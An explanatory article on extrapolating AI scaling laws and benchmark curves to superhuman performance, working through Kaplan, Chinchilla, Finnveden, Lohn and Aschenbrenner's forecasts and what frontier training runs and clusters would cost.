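# Extrapolating AI scaling curves to superhuman performance, and what the training runs would cost

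## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns by predicting text. Since about 2020, developers have relied on the observation that models improve steadily as they are trained with more computation. A *scaling curve* is a fitted relation between an input such as computation and a measure of performance. Some forecasters extend these curves by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), beyond anything a company has built, to a point where the model would outperform people. Their estimates of the cost of reaching that point have ranged from tens of billions of dollars to a trillion.

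Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly* quotes a February 2025 blog post in which OpenAI's chief executive wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input grows tenfold. Suppose that a *training run*, the continuous computation that produces a model, costs $1 million and yields a score of 50, and that a $10 million run yields 60. Each further 10 points would then require a run ten times as expensive, so a score of 70 would cost $100 million and 80 would cost $1 billion.

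Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that computer scientists usually take exponentially rising costs for steady gains as a sign that a problem, or at least the approach to it, is intractable. It also explains that a developer might continue anyway because the value of a better model may rise faster than its cost. If each step costs ten times as much as the previous one but is worth more than ten times as much, the benefits eventually exceed the costs, however bad the early steps look. If each step is worth only three times as much, further steps eventually stop being worth their cost, and the developer has to work out when. Altman's post asserts the more favorable case, that the value of steadily rising intelligence grows super-exponentially. Scaling curves don't measure that value, and Altman runs a company that raises money on the claim.

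So the question is when the next factor of ten is worth its price. Answering it takes some vocabulary.

### Compute and loss

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. For a standard language model two quantities nearly settle it: the number of parameters (N), which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens (D), which are the fragments of text in the training data, somewhat shorter than words. The usual approximation is

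C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The European Commission (2025), which needs such estimates to apply the EU's AI Act, gives this formula for some dense models, which use every parameter on every token. In one of its examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Its other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieve. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent, which is small compared with the factors of ten at issue here.

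*Loss* is the model's average error in predicting the next token. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did follow, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 percent for the right token. Lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because people's writing isn't fully predictable.

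### The loss laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Their exponent for compute was −0.050. Ten to the power −0.050 is 0.89, so a tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11 percent. Halving the loss took about a million times the compute.

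Kaplan and colleagues said they had no theory of why the power laws held, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear. Kaplan and colleagues also showed that their own equations had to fail at some point. Their recommended training runs used so little extra text as compute grew that, at large enough scale, the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that the two laws would conflict at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Developers were training models with about that much compute around two years later.

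By then, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) had corrected the earlier estimate of how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. On Kaplan and colleagues' figures, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. After training over 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Developers had therefore been building models that were too large and training them on too little text.

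They tested this at full scale. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of a standard collection. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6 percent, compared with 60.0 for Gopher. The scaling law is now called Chinchilla too.

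Why the earlier estimate was wrong is still disputed. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed a training schedule of fixed length, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that the schedule made little difference in their small experiments. They traced most of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which are a big share of the total in a tiny model but hardly matter in a large one. When they used the Chinchilla law to simulate the Kaplan study, they got nearly the same answer as the original. This is a concern for extrapolation because a choice about what to count, harmless at large scale, distorted a fit made at small scale, and the resulting line still looked straight.

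The Chinchilla law also has a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, the second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited text. More compute can shrink the two penalties but leaves E where it is. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

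L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Putting Chinchilla's own size into this formula, and then enlarging the model and the text equally, gives the following.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |
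| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than 3 percent. But it removes about a third of the loss above the floor, which is the only part compute can remove, and each further tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left. Whether that is a small gain or a large one depends on how much the last small improvements in prediction are worth, which the formula doesn't measure.

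The floor itself is also uncertain. The original fit put it at 1.69 and the 2024 correction at 1.82. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted the smaller runs from the Chinchilla data and got between 1.89 and 1.91. These estimates differ by up to 0.22, which is more than the entire 0.157 gap between Chinchilla and the floor in the table above. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to low-compute runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times more compute. The formula's predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in compute widened. The extrapolations that matter here cover several orders of magnitude, while a factor of 50 is less than two.

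### A loss is not a score

Researchers measure loss directly, on text they have kept out of training. But the claim that a future model will surpass people rests on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Predicting a benchmark score from compute takes a further inference, which can be wrong even when the predicted loss is right. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether continued improvement in loss would carry over to useful tasks, and warned that a smooth curve could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

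Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, and this improvement mostly carried over to MMLU, where Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. But it did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. An average can therefore rise smoothly while the particular ability someone cares about gets worse.

The two curves also differ in shape. Altman's logarithm describes something like a score, which rises by the same amount with each factor of ten, while the loss in the table falls by less each time. Both can be true only if scores become more sensitive to loss as loss falls, so that each hundredth of a point of loss removed raises the score about one and a half times as much as it did one order of magnitude earlier. That may well happen on some benchmarks over some range, but it has to be shown for each one by fitting benchmark curves. The loss laws' record of close fits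 is not a substitute for that evidence.

### Three sums of money

Discussions of what AI costs often run together three quantities that differ by a factor of ten or more.

The smallest cost is that of a single training run. A developer that rents chips pays the hourly price of a chip multiplied by the number of chip-hours. For a developer that owns its chips, the cost is the value they lose during the run, plus electricity. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost to an owner at $40 million for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Public rental prices gave figures about twice as high on average across the models they studied. Both methods cover only the final run. They estimate that including experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments brings total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Research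 staff are a further expense.

The cost of a run is different from the cost of building the cluster, the chips, servers and networking that perform it. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware behind GPT-4 at $800 million, twenty times the cost of the run. They assume a rate of depreciation at which a three-month run uses up roughly 8 percent of the value the chips had when it began, and the owner can use the chips for other work afterwards, so the two figures are consistent. But somebody had to provide the $800 million before the run, and would have been left with the chips if the model had disappointed.

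The third sum is an industry's yearly *capital expenditure*, or capex, which is what all its companies together spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. It pays for many clusters, and much of their time goes to serving users or to work unrelated to the most advanced models. *AI scaling*, a running collection of data from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Even that share includes the compute used to serve their customers.

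Confusing these sums can make the same plan look cheap or absurdly expensive. Treating the cost of a run as the capital at risk understates that capital, by a factor of twenty in GPT-4's case. Dividing industry capex by the number of new models overstates what a model costs to train. Before interpreting an estimate of a trillion dollars, a reader needs to know which sum it refers to.

### From the curve to a decision

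The calculation starts by fitting a curve from compute to performance and choosing the score that would count as superhuman. The difference between that score and today's, divided by the slope, gives the orders of magnitude of additional compute needed. The next steps are to decide which computation counts toward that number, since developers now use compute for more than training models to predict text, and to convert the result into dollars. The plan must then be checked against physical limits. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined power, chip manufacturing, data and the minimum time a computation takes, but did not fully analyze whether anyone would choose to invest. The remaining questions are how to finance the training, what return to expect, how much to commit and when to stop.

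The order matters because early mistakes end up in an exponent. Suppose the target is 50 points away and the fitted curve gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in computation. Reaching the target would then take five orders of magnitude more computation. If the true gain is 8 points, it would take six and a quarter. A slope one-fifth lower than the fitted one therefore requires about 18 times as much computation as planned.

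## Early extrapolations that reached a trillion-dollar price

In 2020 OpenAI published benchmark scores for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller versions. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden extrapolated those eight sets of scores to models that nobody had built and estimated their cost. His post is worth working through in full because it contains nearly every step of the calculation and its extrapolations have since been tested against later models.

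### From eight models to a curve

The scores covered 11 categories of test, including translation, reading comprehension, arithmetic and choosing the right ending for a story. The models saw a few worked examples and then had to answer new questions. Raw percentages aren't comparable across such tests, since guessing gets half the answers right on a yes-or-no test and almost none in arithmetic. Finnveden therefore rescaled them:

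normalized score = (score − chance score) / (maximum score − chance score)

Suppose a test offers four options and the maximum achievable score is 95 percent. A model that gets 60 percent right has a normalized score of (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 0.5. Finnveden set the maximum about five points above human performance when he had a figure for it. He found no good figure for translation, so he guessed.

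He then averaged over categories instead of individual tests. Arithmetic had 10 tests, compared with about 4.5 in a typical category, and the largest models had suddenly become good at it. This made the average over tests rise sharply at the end, and most of that acceleration disappeared when every category counted equally. Extrapolating the average over tests would therefore have predicted faster progress.

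Finnveden then plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss rather than its size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, which by the scaling laws of the time was far more text than the small ones needed. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, and a plot against size would have understated the gains from making a model larger. Using loss assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on the tests, even if one is much smaller and was trained on much more text.

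He fitted two shapes to the points. One was a straight line, which he expected to be too optimistic above about 90 percent. The other was a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, climbs fastest at 50 percent and flattens as it approaches 100. He considered the sigmoid the more sensible middle guess, though somewhat more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic. If x is the number of orders of magnitude of compute, the sigmoid is

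s = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where x₀ is the point at which the score reaches 50 percent and k sets the steepness. Climbing from 50 to 90 percent takes 2.2/k orders of magnitude, and climbing from 90 to 99 percent takes another 2.4/k. The last nine points cost slightly more factors of ten than the previous forty. With a curve of this shape, the price of "near-perfect" performance depends heavily on what counts as near.

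### From the curve to a price

Finnveden converted loss into compute using the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. Two of those laws conflict for very large models, so there he used the one that implies more compute for a given loss, which relates loss to model size and the amount of text. He also assumed that such models would read each token only once, so the 6 × N × D formula applies. A second set of constants in the Kaplan paper would have raised his compute estimates by a factor of two to five.

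Finnveden estimated the price last, assuming that a dollar bought 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion FLOP, or about 3.2 × 10²³.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at Finnveden's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10²³ | $1.3 million |
| 100 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | $130 million |
| 1,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | $1.3 billion |
| 100,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | $130 billion |
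| 1,000,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | $1.3 trillion |

He judged that scores close to the ceiling were at least three orders of magnitude away, and that five to six would more likely than not be enough, which came to about $100 billion to $1 trillion. Boaz Barak's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) cited higher estimates of GPT-3's own cost, from $5 million to $20 million. Even the lowest would raise the last two rows to $500 billion and $5 trillion.

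Finnveden didn't expect anyone to pay the full price. He estimated that better software would cut it roughly tenfold, even allowing for the difficulty of finding enough text, to between $10 billion and $100 billion. Cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years would reduce it further, to perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion. Together, these two adjustments, both rounded guesses, removed 99 percent of the price.

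He noted that none of the tests stretched the limits of human ability, so no score on them could be direct evidence of superhuman performance. He also didn't think they revealed much about making long-term plans or having new scientific ideas. He expected a model scoring near the ceiling on them to automate a good deal of customer service, routine assistance and research support, but probably not most of the economy, because it would still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

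### What PaLM and GPT-4 did to the curve

The first test came in 2022, when Google published PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden placed its scores on his old graph without refitting the curves. The average landed on the trend, while the categories scattered around it:

- PaLM was above trend on SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language tests. It also made large gains on ANLI, a set of questions that people had written to fool earlier models.
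- It was on trend in common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension.
- It was below trend in question answering, in completing passages, and in Winograd problems, which ask whom or what a pronoun refers to.

Finnveden put little weight on the average because the weighting of the categories was arbitrary. He also pointed out that two years of better training methods should have lifted PaLM above a trend drawn from GPT-3, so merely matching the trend was, if anything, slightly disappointing. The test also covered less than one order of magnitude of compute, since PaLM used about eight times as much as GPT-3 by the 6 × N × D formula, while the trillion-dollar price depended on extrapolating over six orders of magnitude.

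In 2023 Finnveden added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. PaLM-2 repeated PaLM's pattern. Google hadn't published the model's size, so he relied on a leak, and PaLM-2's average was slightly above or slightly below the trend depending on how he converted the leaked figures into compute. For GPT-4 he used an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI had reported scores for only four of the more than twenty tests he was following. GPT-4 beat the trend on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and matched it on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. It fell short on WinoGrande, a larger set of pronoun problems, and on DROP, which mixes reading with arithmetic. Its average across the four was again on trend.

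For these graphs, Finnveden had replaced the Kaplan laws with the Chinchilla law. This made the forecast more optimistic even before he added any new model, because the same performance takes less compute under the Chinchilla law. The two studies had measured loss on different text, divided into different tokens, so their losses weren't directly comparable. To convert between them, Finnveden took each GPT-3 model's reported loss, found the smallest combination of parameters and text that would produce it under the Kaplan laws, and put that combination into the Chinchilla formula. This method assumes that both teams were about equally good at training a model of a given size on a given amount of text.

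### Why the price was too high

GPT-4 reached or nearly reached the ceiling on two of the four tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, it scored 96.3 percent on ARC and 95.3 percent on HellaSwag, but 87.5 on WinoGrande and 80.9 on DROP. The model finished training in August 2022, with about 64 times the compute of GPT-3. In 2020 Finnveden had written that he would be somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough to solve the benchmarks as a whole. OpenAI didn't report scores for most of the other benchmarks, so there is no clear date on which the whole collection was solved.

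At Finnveden's 2020 price per operation, GPT-4's compute would have cost $83 million, which is between Cottier and colleagues' $40 million and OpenAI's figure of about $100 million. His price was therefore about right, and the error was in the number of operations.

Part of that error came from the Kaplan scaling laws, which described a wasteful way of training and which Finnveden had to replace. The averages stayed close to the S-curves, although these had looked like the weakest part of the calculation. They were fitted to eight models, and Finnveden said that he had never had a strong reason to choose that shape.

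The other part was the vagueness of "close to the ceiling". Finnveden's revised curves put an average of 90 percent about one order of magnitude away and 95 percent about three. Counting from GPT-4 at the 2020 price, reaching 90 percent would cost about $800 million and reaching 95 percent about $80 billion. The last five points would multiply the price by a hundred, though nobody considered these tests a measure of superhuman ability. Developers have since moved on to harder tests, and the sums under discussion in 2026 are meant to buy abilities that the earlier tests never measured.

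### Pricing a model by its size

The Chinchilla result made a given score cheaper to reach, but it raised cost estimates in forecasts that started from the size of the model. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, which Finnveden had used for comparison, estimated how many parameters a model would need by analogy with the human brain, then worked out the cost of training it. Chinchilla showed that a model of a given size needed more training text. When Finnveden added this to his copy of Cotra's forecasting model, the median compute requirement rose by about two and a half orders of magnitude, making a given number of parameters several hundred times more expensive to train.

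Barak's calculation shows how quickly a price based on size grows. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that scale was all anyone needed to build a system that could replace an above-average worker in many jobs done at a computer. He guessed that this would take 10 trillion to 100 trillion parameters. The low end came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks that he thought would take at least ten times PaLM's half-trillion parameters to solve fully. The high end matched a rough estimate of the size of the human brain. Since text has to grow in step with the model, a model 100 times larger costs 10,000 times as much to train. Barak took GPT-3 as a model of about 100 billion parameters that had cost $5 million. Ten trillion parameters then cost

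$5 million × 100² = $50 billion

and 100 trillion cost

$5 million × 1,000² = $5 trillion.

The larger model in his guess is ten times the size of the smaller one and would cost a hundred times as much to train. He thought that a system costing more than $100 billion to train might never be built, and noted that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had cost less than $5 billion. Running the model would also be expensive. He estimated that simulating one person would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour with the smaller model and ten times that with the larger.

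Developers didn't follow this path. They no longer publish the sizes of their best models, but Lohn observed in *Scaling AI* (2023) that the top models of the time often had fewer parameters than those from a few years earlier. A target number of parameters was therefore a poor basis for estimating cost.

### A trillion dollars for 91 percent

Lohn, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked how much a larger budget would improve results on a single test. OpenAI had measured how often models of different sizes solved 23 programming problems and found that the results followed a power law in compute. It averaged the logarithm of the success rate over the problems, which gave a measure that was hard to interpret. Lohn converted this measure into an ordinary pass rate, and converted compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million.

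| Training budget | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million (GPT-4) | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | just over 91% |

From the second row to the last, the budget increases ten-thousandfold and the failure rate falls from 26 percent to about 9 percent. The last row is also four orders of magnitude beyond the largest model in the data, and the curve is based on only 23 problems from one of six difficulty levels.

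By November 2023, before Lohn's paper appeared, a system built on GPT-4 had solved a record 94.4 percent of the problems in HumanEval, the benchmark from which the 23 problems came. Its developers had adapted the existing model to programming without training a larger one. On Lohn's curve, reaching that score through scale alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars. The comparison is inexact because the record was for the full benchmark, not the 23 problems. But the full benchmark was probably harder, since GPT-4 on its own scored 67 percent on it and 74 percent on the smaller set.

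A curve fitted to one way of using a model estimates the cost of improving the score in that way. In this case, the returns to scale were indeed poor, but the extrapolated price for the score was far too high because a much cheaper method was already available. Deciding what "scale" means is largely a matter of deciding how to count gains from such methods.

Lohn also expected the flattening curve to restrain spending. The gaps between OpenAI's successive GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, growth in the compute of the largest models appeared to have slowed, and companies seemed more reluctant to increase their spending. He acknowledged that small gains in performance might produce valuable abilities and justify the cost. Companies evidently came to agree, because their spending rose sharply over the next three years.

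### The trillion-dollar cluster

A forecaster can also reach a trillion dollars by extending the trend in spending, without using any benchmark. By rough estimates, GPT-2 cost $40,000 to train, GPT-3 $4 million and GPT-4 $100 million, which are increases of 100 times and then 25 times. If each later generation costs 30 times as much as the last, the next three will cost $3 billion, $90 billion and $2.7 trillion. A generation here means a 30-fold increase in cost, whatever the developer names the model. The trend continues only if each model impresses investors enough that they pay for the next.

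The best-known forecast of this kind is in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he assumed that the compute used to train the largest models would keep growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. He measured clusters in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

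| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost of the cluster | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

At the 2022 price per chip, the last cluster would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner estimated about $1 trillion by assuming that computing power per dollar improves by about 35 percent a year. The cluster would use more than 20 percent of US electricity production. He thought this was feasible with natural gas, and expected power to be a tighter constraint than chips.

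Aschenbrenner's trillion dollars is the price of a cluster, while Finnveden's was the price of a single training run. Aschenbrenner priced the whole cluster, arguing that nobody can rent one of the world's largest for just three months and that the developer also needs it for experiments and failed runs. If hardware still cost twenty times as much as a training run, as it did for GPT-4, his cluster would perform runs costing about $50 billion each, and a trillion-dollar run would need a $20 trillion cluster.

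He thought a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The trillion-dollar cluster was for going beyond AGI, or for the case in which AGI proved harder to reach than he expected. He forecast how much companies would be willing and able to build, based on revenue, earlier investment booms and the supply of power and chips.

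The table's 2026 row lists one gigawatt of power. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in operation, had 946 megawatts for its computers. A single training run may not use all of that capacity, but the power forecast has held up for two years.

The 2030 row looks much less secure. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites a projection of 10 gigawatts for training clusters by the end of the decade. That equals Aschenbrenner's figure for 2028 and is a tenth of his figure for 2030, even though both projections start from similar facts.

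Aschenbrenner also forecast that total AI investment would be about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026 and $8 trillion in 2030. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) judged in June that investment was ahead of his projections. Its author says that AI probably wrote more than 30 percent of the text, so its grades should be read with some caution.

The same scorecard found revenue well behind Aschenbrenner's forecast, which suggested that a company such as Google or Microsoft might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. That spring, OpenAI's revenue was running at a little over $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $20 billion. The gap has narrowed quickly since then. In November, Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. Aschenbrenner had expected investment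 to outpace revenue for a time, since companies have to order chips and build clusters years before they can sell what the models produce, but his forecast for the rest of the decade depends on revenue continuing to come in.

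## Fitting a curve from compute to benchmark scores

Finnveden's S-curves stayed close to the average scores of later models, up to about 64 times GPT-3's compute. Anyone estimating the cost of a larger run now has more models to fit and more ways to fit them. The oldest method predicts loss from compute and then scores from loss, while a simpler one predicts scores directly from compute. Newer methods put many benchmarks on one scale, or rate a model by the length of the tasks it completes.

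### From compute to loss to score

The two-step method starts from a loss law such as the corrected Chinchilla formula. The forecaster puts in each model's parameters and training tokens, obtains its loss L, and fits a curve from loss to score:

s = 1/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at which the score reaches 50 percent, and k sets how sharply the score rises as loss falls. David Owen, in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), expressed the loss as *scaled compute*, the compute that a model with the best balance of size and training text would need to reach it. This puts a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on too little on the same axis.

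The method needs each model's parameter count, number of training tokens and benchmark score. Owen had these for 36 model sizes across 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Developers have since stopped publishing parameter and token counts for their best models, so outsiders can rarely apply the method to them.

Forecasters do sometimes see the loss itself. OpenAI has published data on its models' perplexity, another way of expressing loss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reanalyzed the data in November 2026 and found that progress had sped up around March. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text, and then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing power in quick succession. If that is right, the jump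 is delayed progress, and a forecaster who extended its slope would greatly overestimate future progress.

### The scaling paradox

Using loss to predict benchmark scores from compute raises a puzzle that the philosopher Toby Ord named in *The Scaling Paradox*. Scaling works very badly when judged by loss, yet people who used GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 in turn saw enormous differences between them.

The usual reply is that small reductions in loss can bring large gains in ability. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that a model learns spelling, grammar and common phrases early, so the last improvements in prediction have to come from harder things such as logic and knowledge of the world. Suppose, for example, that one token in a hundred can be predicted only by following an argument. If a model learns to follow such arguments, and the probability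 it gives the right token rises from 10 percent to 90 percent, its loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.11. Averaged over all hundred tokens, the fall is only 0.022, which is about what the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts for an increase in training compute from 5.9 × 10²⁵ to 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

But the same 0.022 could also come from slightly better guesses at punctuation throughout the text, which nobody would notice. The reply explains how the paradox might resolve, but whether it does for the abilities a buyer wants depends on the second curve, which maps loss to score.

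### From compute straight to score

The direct method fits the score to the base-10 logarithm of training compute, with either a straight line or the sigmoid that Finnveden used. It needs only a score and an estimate of compute for each model, but it doesn't separate the effect of compute from the effects of other improvements made at the same time. If the larger models in the sample are also newer, they benefited from better training methods and cleaner text, and the fitted slope will overstate how much a developer would gain from buying more chips alone.

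Scores on the hardest tests now rise so fast that there are few data points to fit a curve to. In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) recorded a score of 19 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of that tier.

The forecaster must also choose the shape of the curve. Suppose four hypothetical models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, score 31, 40, 50 and 60 percent. The best-fitting straight line rises 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The best-fitting sigmoid has a steepness (k) of 0.4 and reaches 50 percent at 10²⁴ FLOP.

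| Training compute (FLOP) | Observed score | Straight line | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 31 | 30.7 | 31.0 |
| 10²³ | 40 | 40.4 | 40.1 |
| 10²⁴ | 50 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| 10²⁵ | 60 | 59.8 | 59.9 |
| 10²⁷ | | 79.2 | 76.9 |
| 10²⁹ | | 98.6 | 88.1 |

The straight line and the sigmoid both pass within half a point of every observation. They differ by 2.3 points at 100 times the compute of the largest model, and by 10.5 points at 10,000 times. The difference in cost is much larger, because a score of 95 percent takes about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the straight line and 2 × 10³¹ on the sigmoid, more than 500 times as much. Even training a model at 10²⁷ FLOP, where the curves are 2.3 points apart, might not settle which is right, because such forecasts are usually off by more than that.

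The sigmoid is sometimes the less cautious choice. Suppose the scores so far are 0.7, 1.8 and 4.7 percent, from models again spaced one order of magnitude apart in compute. Four orders further on, a straight line reaches about 13 percent and a sigmoid about 71. If the third score had been 3.7, the sigmoid would reach only about 54. Owen found that extrapolation needs some existing progress on the benchmark, because data from poorly performing models are little help in predicting when the steep part of the curve will come.

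### How well the predictions held

To test the two-step method, Owen hid the models with the most scaled compute, fitted curves to the rest, and compared the predictions with the hidden scores. He mainly used BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 difficult ones. Predictions one order of magnitude ahead missed the average BIG-Bench Hard score by a mean of 6 percentage points and individual BIG-Bench task scores by a mean of 18, and errors grew as the curves were extrapolated further. More than half of the single-task predictions came within 10 points, so a minority of tasks with very large errors accounts for much of the 18-point average.

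Averaging helps because tasks that score above their curves offset tasks that score below them. If the errors on 23 tasks were independent, averaging would cut an 18-point error to about 4. As a rough check, the 6-point error that Owen found suggests that the tasks share part of their error, which adding more tasks can't remove. On a curve that gains 10 points per order of magnitude, a 6-point error shifts the estimate of the compute needed for a given score by a factor of four, and an 18-point error shifts it by a factor of about 60.

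Owen also forecast that BIG-Bench performance would pass the human level, which he put at 80 percent, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with a 90 percent chance of passing it by 5 × 10²⁶. Google's 2023 Gemini report gave GPT-4 a score of 83.1 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. If GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as is commonly estimated, it passed the human level with about a third of the compute in Owen's central estimate. The comparison is loose because Google had models write out their reasoning before answering.

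OpenAI has reported a more impressive prediction, made from inside the company. Before GPT-4 finished training, its staff recorded a forecast of how often the model would solve programming problems from HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. They fitted a power law:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = a × C^(−k)

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes the prediction as very accurate for the group of 23 problems that Lohn later used. The forecasts for five other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The extrapolation succeeded over three orders of magnitude, a much longer range than in Owen's test. But OpenAI had two advantages that an outsider combining scores from several companies lacks. It trained the small models by similar methods to the large one, and it left out the 15 hardest problems.

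The same report shows extrapolation failing on a task called hindsight neglect. Models had to judge whether a bet had been worth taking, even when the outcome suggested otherwise. Earlier models had done worse as they grew, so extending the curve would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. If the most important abilities emerge this way, a curve fitted to smaller models is a poor basis for spending billions on a larger one.

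Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. If the answer to a sum is ten tokens long and only a perfect answer earns credit, a model that gets each token right 50 percent of the time scores about 0.1 percent. At 70 percent per token it scores 2.8 percent, and at 90 percent it scores 35 percent. Equal gains in per-token accuracy therefore produce a sharp jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the jumps became smooth slopes. In BIG-Bench, more than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

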